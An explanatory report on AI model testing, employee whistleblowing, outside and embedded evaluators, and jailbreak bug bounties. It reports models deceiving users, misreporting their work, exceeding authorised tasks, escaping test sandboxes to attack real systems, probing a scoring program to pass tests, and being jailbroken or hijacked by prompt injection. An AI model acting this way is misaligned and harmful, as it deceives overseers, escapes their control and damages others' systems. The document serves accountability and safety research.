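In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. In internal tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would use external tools when this was unsafe. The New York Times also reported that it had failed to meet OpenAI's safety standards (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

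Jain told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. It had, however, become less prone to "laziness", or making less effort when a task became hard. The two results are related, because a model that keeps going through difficulties is more useful but may also keep going when it should stop and ask. This mattered especially for GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had designed it to do complex work in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, with little human help. A user who wasn't watching would depend on the model's own account of its work.

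The decision fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o episode. The company had already gone further with the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, which it says had to pass an alignment test before staff could use it internally. But this time the model had done badly on OpenAI's tests for the behaviour, which is much stronger evidence than a tester's feeling that something was off. So we can't tell from this case whether the company would now delay a popular update on its testers' impressions alone.

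Other events may also have influenced the decision. On 20 September a different OpenAI model got round its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Mint. The company then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions. A few weeks later, OpenAI would have found it hard to defend releasing a model known to exceed its instructions, whatever its exact scores.

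### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Everyone in these cases had been asked to test the model, but Shane Jones began testing Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, unasked and in his own time in late 2023. He was a software engineering manager at Microsoft who didn't work on the product. Copilot Designer used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model, so both companies had some responsibility for the images it produced.

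On 1 December 2023, Jones told Microsoft that he had found a way past DALL-E 3's safeguards, and Microsoft advised him to report it to OpenAI. He said he heard nothing back. On 14 December, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3 until it had dealt with the problem. According to Jones, Microsoft's legal department then demanded that he delete the letter, and he did.

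In late January 2024, sexualised fake images of Taylor Swift spread across social media, and press reports linked some of them to Microsoft's image tool. On 30 January Jones wrote to Washington state's two senators, Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, and to Representative Adam Smith and the state's attorney general. He described his earlier warnings and asked for a way employees could report such problems without fear of retaliation.

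Microsoft disputed his account of the risk. It said it had referred him to OpenAI because the report concerned an OpenAI product, and that a senior Microsoft manager had also passed on his feedback. Microsoft said its teams had tried his techniques and found that they did not get past the filters in any of its image generators. OpenAI said it had investigated the report the day it received it and also found that the technique did not bypass its safety systems.

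No independent party has publicly established who was right. Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between a model and the product built on it, since a trick can get a model to attempt a forbidden image while a separate filter still blocks the result. That wouldn't fully explain the disagreement, because Jones maintained that he had produced harmful images.

His other complaint was that short, ordinary prompts could make Copilot Designer produce disturbing pictures. Asking for "pro-choice" images returned pictures of demons and infants, and a prompt about car accidents produced sexualised pictures of women beside the wrecks. On 6 March 2024 he reported this in letters to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to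 warn users and stop rating the Android app as suitable for everyone. He also asked the board for an independent review of how the company handled reports like his.

Microsoft replied that it had internal channels for investigating and fixing such problems, and that it encouraged employees to use them so that it could test their claims. It had also arranged meetings for product leaders and its Office of Responsible AI to review Jones's reports. Jones thought this wasn't enough. He told CNBC that the Copilot team received more than 1,000 pieces of feedback a day and had told him it dealt only with the most serious. A company that gets this much feedback can't withdraw a product every time an employee finds an ugly image, and much of what Jones found was offensive rather than dangerous. However, Microsoft's own red team considers a harmful result probably worse when an ordinary user can get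 it by accident, as Jones's second complaint described.

Within days of the letter to the FTC, Copilot Designer was blocking several of the prompts Jones had used, including "pro choice" and requests for pictures of children with assault rifles. CNBC found that the prompt about car accidents still worked. Microsoft said it was continually adjusting its filters, so it may already have been working on the changes, but the timing suggests that publicity sped them up. The tool stayed available, and the FTC is not known to have brought a public case over it.

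### Raising a concern inside the company

An employee who disagrees with a release decision usually starts with a manager or the team responsible. If that fails, they may be able to use a formal channel. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, revised in January 2026, covers contractors and interns as well as employees (OpenAI, 2026). They can write to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a reporting service that lets them exchange messages with the company anonymously. OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, meaning they reasonably believe it needs attention.

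The policy treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. If an employee reports misconduct such as fraud or harassment, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. If the allegation is credible, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or a company policy.

When an OpenAI employee raises a safety concern, such as a model's unsafe output or a gap in red-teaming, compliance staff review it, but OpenAI explicitly does not consider this a formal investigation. The staff consult specialists to check whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. They may conclude that those people have already considered the issue, or pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. They tell the employee when the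 review has ended, but OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for the review.

This difference makes sense because an investigator can establish whether someone falsified a record, while two competent people can look at the same jailbreak and disagree about whether it should delay a launch. But a review can find that the proper executives knew about a danger and accepted it, which does little to resolve the concern of an employee who thinks those executives are wrong. The employee may have more success reporting a suspected intentional breach of OpenAI's safety policies, because such a breach counts as misconduct.

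OpenAI also lists reports from employees among the ways it may detect a safety incident. A report could therefore lead its response teams to contain a problem and look for the cause. The company would separately check whether it had to notify the authorities.

Companies do not always disclose findings, even after acting on them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted that it had not told the public about the episode and promised rules for disclosing such behaviour.

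Confidentiality terms limit what employees can reveal about a problem they find. OpenAI bars current and former staff from disclosing trade secrets, and OpenAI (2026) defends the ban partly by arguing that its technology matters to US national security. The company allows disclosures that the law protects, such as a report to a government agency, and employees don't have to notify it first. It treats leaking confidential information to journalists as misconduct.

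In May 2024, Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. Anthropic promised in its 2025 scaling policy not to use such agreements to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. It also gave staff an anonymous way to report suspected breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

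### What whistleblower law protects

Company policies can change, and an employee who suffers retaliation may need a right that a court will enforce. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives some AI workers such a right. Developers of the models trained with the most computing power may not punish a protected employee for reporting certain safety concerns, or use a contract to prevent such a report. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to report a concern.

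SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of a few ways, such as expert help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control.

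That threshold is lower than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but most of the findings in this section would still fall below it. A flattering chatbot probably wouldn't meet it, despite its possible effects on vulnerable users. Biased answers, privacy leaks and ordinary fraud would usually fall outside the catastrophic-risk provision too. If the Act had existed in 2024, Jones would have had trouble meeting either condition, since image safety wasn't his job and offensive pictures are not a catastrophe of this kind. The Act doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper instead of one of the listed recipients.

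Older California law protects a wider group of employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to someone in authority at work. Engineers don't need a safety job to be protected, but they do need reason to believe that the company has broken a law or regulation, and a developer can make a dangerous model without breaking one.

Federal law also gives no general protection to employees who report a model simply because they think it is unsafe. It does protect them from retaliation if they report securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission, for example if a company misleads investors about its safety tests. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets a person reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025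 to cover reports of substantial and specific dangers from AI, even where no law has been broken, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. OpenAI extends its own protection in the EU to good-faith reports of potential breaches, even when it is unclear how the law applies. This is useful when the rules are new and few people know exactly what they require.

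European law can also protect someone who goes public, but only in limited circumstances. They are covered if they have already reported the problem to the company or an authority and neither took appropriate action in time. They are also covered if they reasonably believe the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. In every case, the complaint must concern a possible breach of EU law. A tester who dislikes a model's personality would have to show this first, and would struggle to meet the other conditions.

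## How do outside experts and governments test models for the companies?

Employees who report a problem may risk their jobs. Outside testers face less of that risk, but they need the company's permission to examine a model before its release. Companies give this permission to individual specialists, research groups, commercial firms and government institutes. The companies also set conditions that affect what the testers can find and how much of it the public learns.

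### How OpenAI runs an outside test

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers for its major releases since its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company organises this work.

OpenAI's staff first ask what could go wrong, who might cause the harm and who might suffer it, and then look for testers who know the subject. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the chance that the model would act on its own or seek power. DALL-E 3 raised more concern about misleading images and stereotypes, so it needed different testers. OpenAI may also want a mix of languages, countries and ages among the testers. Once they start, the testers can add risks that the staff overlooked.

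The company then chooses which version of the model to hand over. Testers can try a version without safeguards early enough for their findings to influence the rest of its training. But this version is harder to use and may seem less capable than the finished model, and the results may be out of date by the release. A later version may still lack the monitoring and account bans that protect the public product. Testers can try the version with every safeguard only after customers have started using it.

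Companies also give testers instructions and access to the model. Some testers may explore a new ability however they like, while others get a specific danger to investigate and a set format for their results. Testers with a direct software connection can automate their prompts. The ordinary chat window better shows what a customer would experience. OpenAI has also built screens that display several answers side by side.

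For each finding, a tester usually records the prompt and the answer, the type of risk, a rating such as low, medium or high, and the reasons for the rating. OpenAI's staff then decide whether the answer breaks one of the company's policies. If no policy covers it, they may write one or change how they want the model to behave. The company decides whether the answer counts as a failure, even if the outside expert rated the risk as high. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable.

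OpenAI turns some of the testers' findings into repeatable tests. After testers of DALL-E 3 found weaknesses involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs. A classifier based on GPT-4 then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or adequately rewritten the forbidden ones. Testers talking to GPT-4o noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. OpenAI built a safeguard against this and a test that detects when the model departs from its assigned voice.

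Repeatable tests matter because human red-teaming is slow and expensive. Experts also need to know more as the models improve, to tell a dangerous answer from a merely impressive one. Ahmad and colleagues add that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds", meaning someone outside the company should define how much risk is too much. OpenAI still sets its own thresholds in its Preparedness Framework.

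### Who tests the models now

The British government funds the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests what models can do and how well their safeguards hold. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes his team's two years of work with most of the leading AI companies. The team looks for universal jailbreaks, reports them and helps the company fix them. The companies' filters may be switched off during capability tests. The institute publishes some results itself, and companies summarise others in their system cards.

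Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the two companies agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The American and British institutes also agreed to work together on feedback to the companies. Both institutes are publicly funded, so they don't need developers' fees, but they still need developers' cooperation to see models early.

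METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is funded by donations. It takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies have given it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Early in 2026, METR spent four weeks assessing the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. METR wrote the report and said that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions.

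Apollo Research specialises in testing whether a model might secretly work against its developer. Its head, Marius Hobbhahn, wants outside testing to begin during training. He told Axios that release to the public is "no longer the important barrier for harm" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). His position makes sense when a company's staff use a model for months before customers can. The incidents of summer 2026 also showed that a model can cause trouble before its release.

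Other testers have narrower assignments. SecureBio, a nonprofit, reviews what Anthropic writes about biological and chemical weapons. Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, is arranging to test Anthropic's models and attack their safeguards. Anthropic gives such testers less information than it gives METR, and they need Anthropic's approval to publish.

### The jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

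The British institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch in 2026. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked during long tasks in which the model used tools to find software flaws and develop ways to exploit them. They also didn't appear to make the model worse at hacking, which would have made them of little use to criminals.

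OpenAI reproduced the attacks the institute had reported and added protections against them. It also argues in the system card that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards can stop an attacker who has completed one of them. Its automated searches for universal jailbreaks had used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a common AI chip.

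The institute's staff are unusually skilled, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary criminal could do the same. But OpenAI had put great effort into the safeguards before each round, and the testers still got through. Even if OpenAI is right that it fixed every attack it knew about, the next expert may find another.

The institute had a similar result with GPT-5.5. Its testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from confirming that the final version worked.

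### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In an unusual exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August 2025. They looked for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine human oversight. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models because these would have interfered with the tests.

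PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* summarises the results. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, two models trained to reason at length before answering, to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, particularly that they would help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted and at recognising gaps in their knowledge, but did less well against jailbreaks. On tests for scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim, they did very well on some and very badly on others.

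A rival has a commercial reason to look hard for faults, and the staff and computers to do it. It also has a reason to soften its criticism, since its own models will be tested next. Anthropic's praise for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini carries some weight because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest. However, the exchange showed little about how easily customers could misuse the finished products, because the filters were relaxed for the tests. By the time they published the results, both companies had also released newer models, which they said did better.

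### When the tests reached real targets

Testers find out whether a model can hack by giving it something to attack, usually an imitation network that they try to keep the model inside. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of such a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked, apparently so that they could pass the test.

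The three intrusions by Claude models described earlier happened during misconfigured cyber evaluations going back to April. After finding them, Anthropic suspended cyber testing by outside evaluators while it improved its precautions, and later resumed it. A pause like this protects other people's computers, but while it lasts, outsiders cannot check the developer's claims about hacking.

Government testers can also lose control of a test. In August the British institute disclosed that it had reviewed 122 test runs of seven models and found 19 actions that went beyond the assignment. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters against cyber misuse. The results don't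 show how often a customer's model would behave this way.

Testers allow models internet access partly because a realistic test needs realistic material. One evaluator told Axios that, to test responsibly whether models could exploit unpublished software flaws, he would have to buy information about such flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the governments of Russia and North Korea also bid for it. An AI company suggested that its model could search for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would have been much cheaper, but the model would have tested any vulnerable systems it found without their owners' consent.

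### What testers give up for access

Much of the dispute about independence arises because the companies choose who tests them. A tester who publishes an embarrassing report may not get access to the next model, and even testers who take no fees need that access to do their work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided, with no common rules to protect the evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says "the problem, as always, is money" in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

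Testers also have limited time, and one with a few weeks can easily miss a fault that appears only in long use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the test settings. More time would help, but a test would still differ from ordinary use.

An outsider who refuses a company's conditions for access can test only what the public can buy. They cannot see internal models, read training records or question the engineers. METR's work at Anthropic shows what this access can reveal. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.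 It also compared Anthropic's public risk report with the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR was able to publish this conclusion, which no outsider could have reached from the public report alone.

But readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so and to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. The removal is more serious because much of the missing evidence was ambiguous, and other experts might have read it differently.

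Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger. He also called the information commercially sensitive. The safety argument is reasonable, but it also suits the company's business interests, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted.

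Government-backed tests can also go unpublished. In October 2024 about 40 researchers took part in a red-teaming exercise with NIST and found 139 ways past the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST never published the report. WIRED later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that NIST had held back several AI documents to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. Testers who depend on a government may have to consider its politics, as they would a company's business interests.

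### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and uses some of the same records and tools as its staff. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

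Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings. METR can publicly object to a redaction if it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

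These terms were better than the evaluators might have expected. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they worried about their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Early in the preparations, in October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but evaluators will find it harder to get candid answers if staff think talking is dangerous.

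On 16 November, OpenAI named four partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

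Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment starting in early December. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member who takes part. The staff will see a few models, at least one of them internal, as well as selected tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will write its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and it can't publish results about internal models. It will send the complete version to the safety committee of OpenAI's board. If OpenAI refuses a request for more access, Transluce will say so publicly.

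Apollo has more time, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

Critics say that this falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage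 employees who have something uncomfortable to report.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but he too considers Altman's pledge unmet. He is right on the published terms, since an employee could read internal messages and talk to colleagues without asking first. Anthropic has come closer to its own promise with METR, although SecureBio and Faculty still need permission to publish.

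Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment early in 2027, with broader access, but they haven't agreed the details.

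## Where can an independent researcher report a problem, and what will be accepted?

METR, Apollo and Transluce work inside AI companies by agreement, but most researchers have no such agreement. They test the public product and report any failures through whatever channel the company has opened to outsiders. Companies have long accepted reports of ordinary security flaws this way, such as a login page that lets one customer read another's chats. They are more selective about jailbreak reports and often pay nothing for them.

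### What the main programmes cover

Google's rules are fairly typical. In October 2025 it opened a bug bounty program for its AI products, offering up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, for flaws such as a prompt injection that makes an assistant tamper with a victim's account or send the victim's data to an attacker. Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks or harmful answers through the program, and asks people to report them with the in-product feedback button. It argued that fixing these problems takes long-term work on trends across many reports, which doesn't suit a program that rewards individuals for single bugs.

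Microsoft offered up to $30,000 in 2025 for security flaws in its Copilot assistants, but nothing for a bad answer that affects only the person who asked for it. Meta similarly treated a way of extracting private training data from its Llama models as a bug that could earn a reward, but sent complaints about harmful answers to a feedback form. xAI, the developer of Grok, restricted the testing itself. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 told users not to bypass safeguards unless they belonged to an official red team or otherwise had the company's permission.

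OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, mainly those that could help someone make a biological weapon. The table compares their programmes with Google's and Microsoft's.

| Programme | Accepted | Excluded | Open to | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty (2026) | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evasion of account controls | Ordinary jailbreaks | The public | $7,500, according to press reports |
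| OpenAI, Bio Bounty (2026) | Universal jailbreaks on set biology questions | Other jailbreaks | Approved applicants | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty (2026) | Universal jailbreaks on set biology questions | Narrow jailbreaks, software flaws | Approved applicants | $35,000 |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber programme (2026) | Jailbreaks that unblock dangerous hacking tasks | Fraud without hacking, game cheating, leaked system prompts | Security researchers | No figure in the launch post |
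| Google, AI bounty (2025) | Harmful actions and data theft through AI products | Jailbreaks, harmful answers | The public | $30,000 |
| Microsoft, Copilot bounty (2025) | Security flaws | Bad answers that affect only the user who asked | The public | $30,000 |

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

In 2024 OpenAI paid outsiders for security flaws but almost never for problems with a model's behaviour. It told researchers to report those through a separate form, and said it might reward academic work on model safety "in some very limited cases". On 25 March 2026 it opened the Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for some harmful flaws that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Staff from the safety and security programmes sort the reports and can pass them to each other, so a report sent to the wrong programme shouldn't be lost.

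One of the three categories covers agents, AI systems that act for their users by browsing websites or using other tools. The standard case is a prompt injection, where an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. OpenAI accepts such a report only if the attack works in at least 50% of attempts. It also accepts reports of one of its agents performing a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale. For any other harmful action by an agent, the researcher has to show "plausible and material harm". An agent that forwards its user's tax return after reading a stranger's web page would probably meet that standard.

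The proprietary information category covers answers that reveal secrets about how OpenAI's models reason, and other leaks of company secrets. This protects OpenAI's business at least as much as its users. The remaining category, account and platform integrity, covers ways to defeat the controls against automated use, fake a trustworthy account or get around a ban. If a flaw gives someone access to data or features beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants it reported to its security bounty instead.

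ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* lists further conditions. The flaw must be in an active product, and OpenAI must be able to fix it by following clear steps. Researchers may attack only their own test accounts, so they can't demonstrate an agent hijack on a real customer. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives a maximum reward of $7,500, for a severe flaw that the researcher can reproduce consistently. By comparison, OpenAI has offered up to $100,000 for exceptional security flaws since 2025.

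The 50% rule saves OpenAI's staff from investigating failures they may be unable to reproduce. But an attacker can make money from a much less reliable attack. If 10,000 people's agents read a malicious web page and the attack works on 5% of them, it has 500 victims but still doesn't qualify as a valid report in this category. A researcher who makes only a few attempts may also fall below 50% by chance.

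### Why OpenAI leaves out ordinary jailbreaks

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the Safety Bug Bounty, such as those that make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone can find with a search engine. Its announcement doesn't give a reason. However, ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that every flaw must have a clear fix because the programme pays for bug fixes and can't reward requests for "general product improvements". The same reasoning would rule out many jailbreaks.

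There are also good practical reasons to leave jailbreaks out. Anyone with patience can produce them, and many are rewordings of the same trick, so a company that paid for each one could keep paying for the same underlying weakness without ever fixing it. Reviewers would also have less time for reports of hijacked agents, which can hurt a user who has done nothing wrong.

The Spanish security blog El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) argues against the exclusion on the grounds that a jailbreak gives an attacker new abilities merely through access to a vulnerable model, and the more the model can do, the more the attacker gains. The objection is serious now that models can find software flaws and write the code to exploit them. OpenAI illustrates the exclusion with rude language, but it is harder to justify for a jailbreak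 that gets a model to run a convincing fraud or encourage someone to harm themselves.

OpenAI may reward a flaw outside its three categories if the flaw creates a direct path to user harm and the researcher can identify "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition is hard to meet because many known weaknesses of language models have no discrete fix. A researcher could therefore find a dangerous jailbreak and fail to qualify because the problem can't be fixed in a few steps. OpenAI could still accept these reports without promising to pay for them, and pay only for the few that reveal something new.

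### The biology bounties

OpenAI does pay for jailbreaks related to biological weapons, through a private programme. It invited applications in August and September 2025 on a page titled *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*. Contestants had to find one prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten of OpenAI's questions about biological and chemical dangers, each time from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. The first to do so would receive $25,000. The first team to get all ten answers using several different prompts would receive $10,000.

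The next version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), was easier in one respect because it asked only five questions, all on biology, for the same $25,000. If a jailbreak works on 80% of such questions, and success on one doesn't affect the next, it would get through five in a row about 33% of the time (0.8^5) and ten only 11% (0.8^10). A win against GPT-5.5 would therefore be weaker evidence of a universal jailbreak than a win against GPT-5. The contest also covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application, so a result might not apply to ChatGPT.

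On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into a permanent programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The programme began covering GPT-5.6 that day and stopped covering GPT-5.5 after 27 July. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the two earlier contests, the agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

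Anthropic has run similar contests since 2024, when it offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard it had not yet released. It raised the maximum to $25,000 for a later round, which tested defences it was preparing for more capable models. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes the current version, which has no closing date and pays up to $35,000. The programme runs on HackerOne, which manages bug bounties for other organisations. Accepted researchers receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with the same classifiers that customers face. Anthropic grades the model's answers for detail and accuracy, and pays more for better ones.

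In the contests for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI promised the full sum only to the first winner. A team that came second with a completely different jailbreak might get a smaller award or nothing. Anthropic pays for each novel universal jailbreak, which gives researchers a reason to keep looking after someone else has won.

When a contestant wins, the company learns that one prompt got past its safeguards on every question in the set, and it can study that prompt. This is good evidence of a weakness in the safeguards, but it doesn't establish that a criminal could make a weapon, because the contest doesn't measure uplift. Anthropic's grading for accuracy partly addresses this, since a detailed but wrong answer is less useful to an attacker.

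A contest that nobody wins is harder to interpret, because the safeguards may be strong or the contestants may have been few, busy or less skilled than the attackers the company fears. In one of Anthropic's earlier challenges, which had eight levels, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Only one team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, and another did it with a "borderline-universal" one. With 30 participants instead of 339, Anthropic could easily have had no winner and thought its defences were better than they were.

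Two more teams passed all eight levels of that challenge with several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid four teams $55,000 in total, and its rules set prizes of $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first set of separate ones. The larger prize makes sense for a company that wants to find its most general weakness, but eight answers obtained with eight prompts are just as useful to a real attacker as eight obtained with one. An attacker can also divide a question among several accounts or put part of it to another company's model, and a contest built around a single prompt measures little of this.

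### Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic added a cybersecurity programme after its dispute with the US government over Claude Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reported in early July that the company would let researchers submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the model through HackerOne. El lado del mal called this a major change in how seriously companies take jailbreaks, and contrasted it with OpenAI's exclusion of them.

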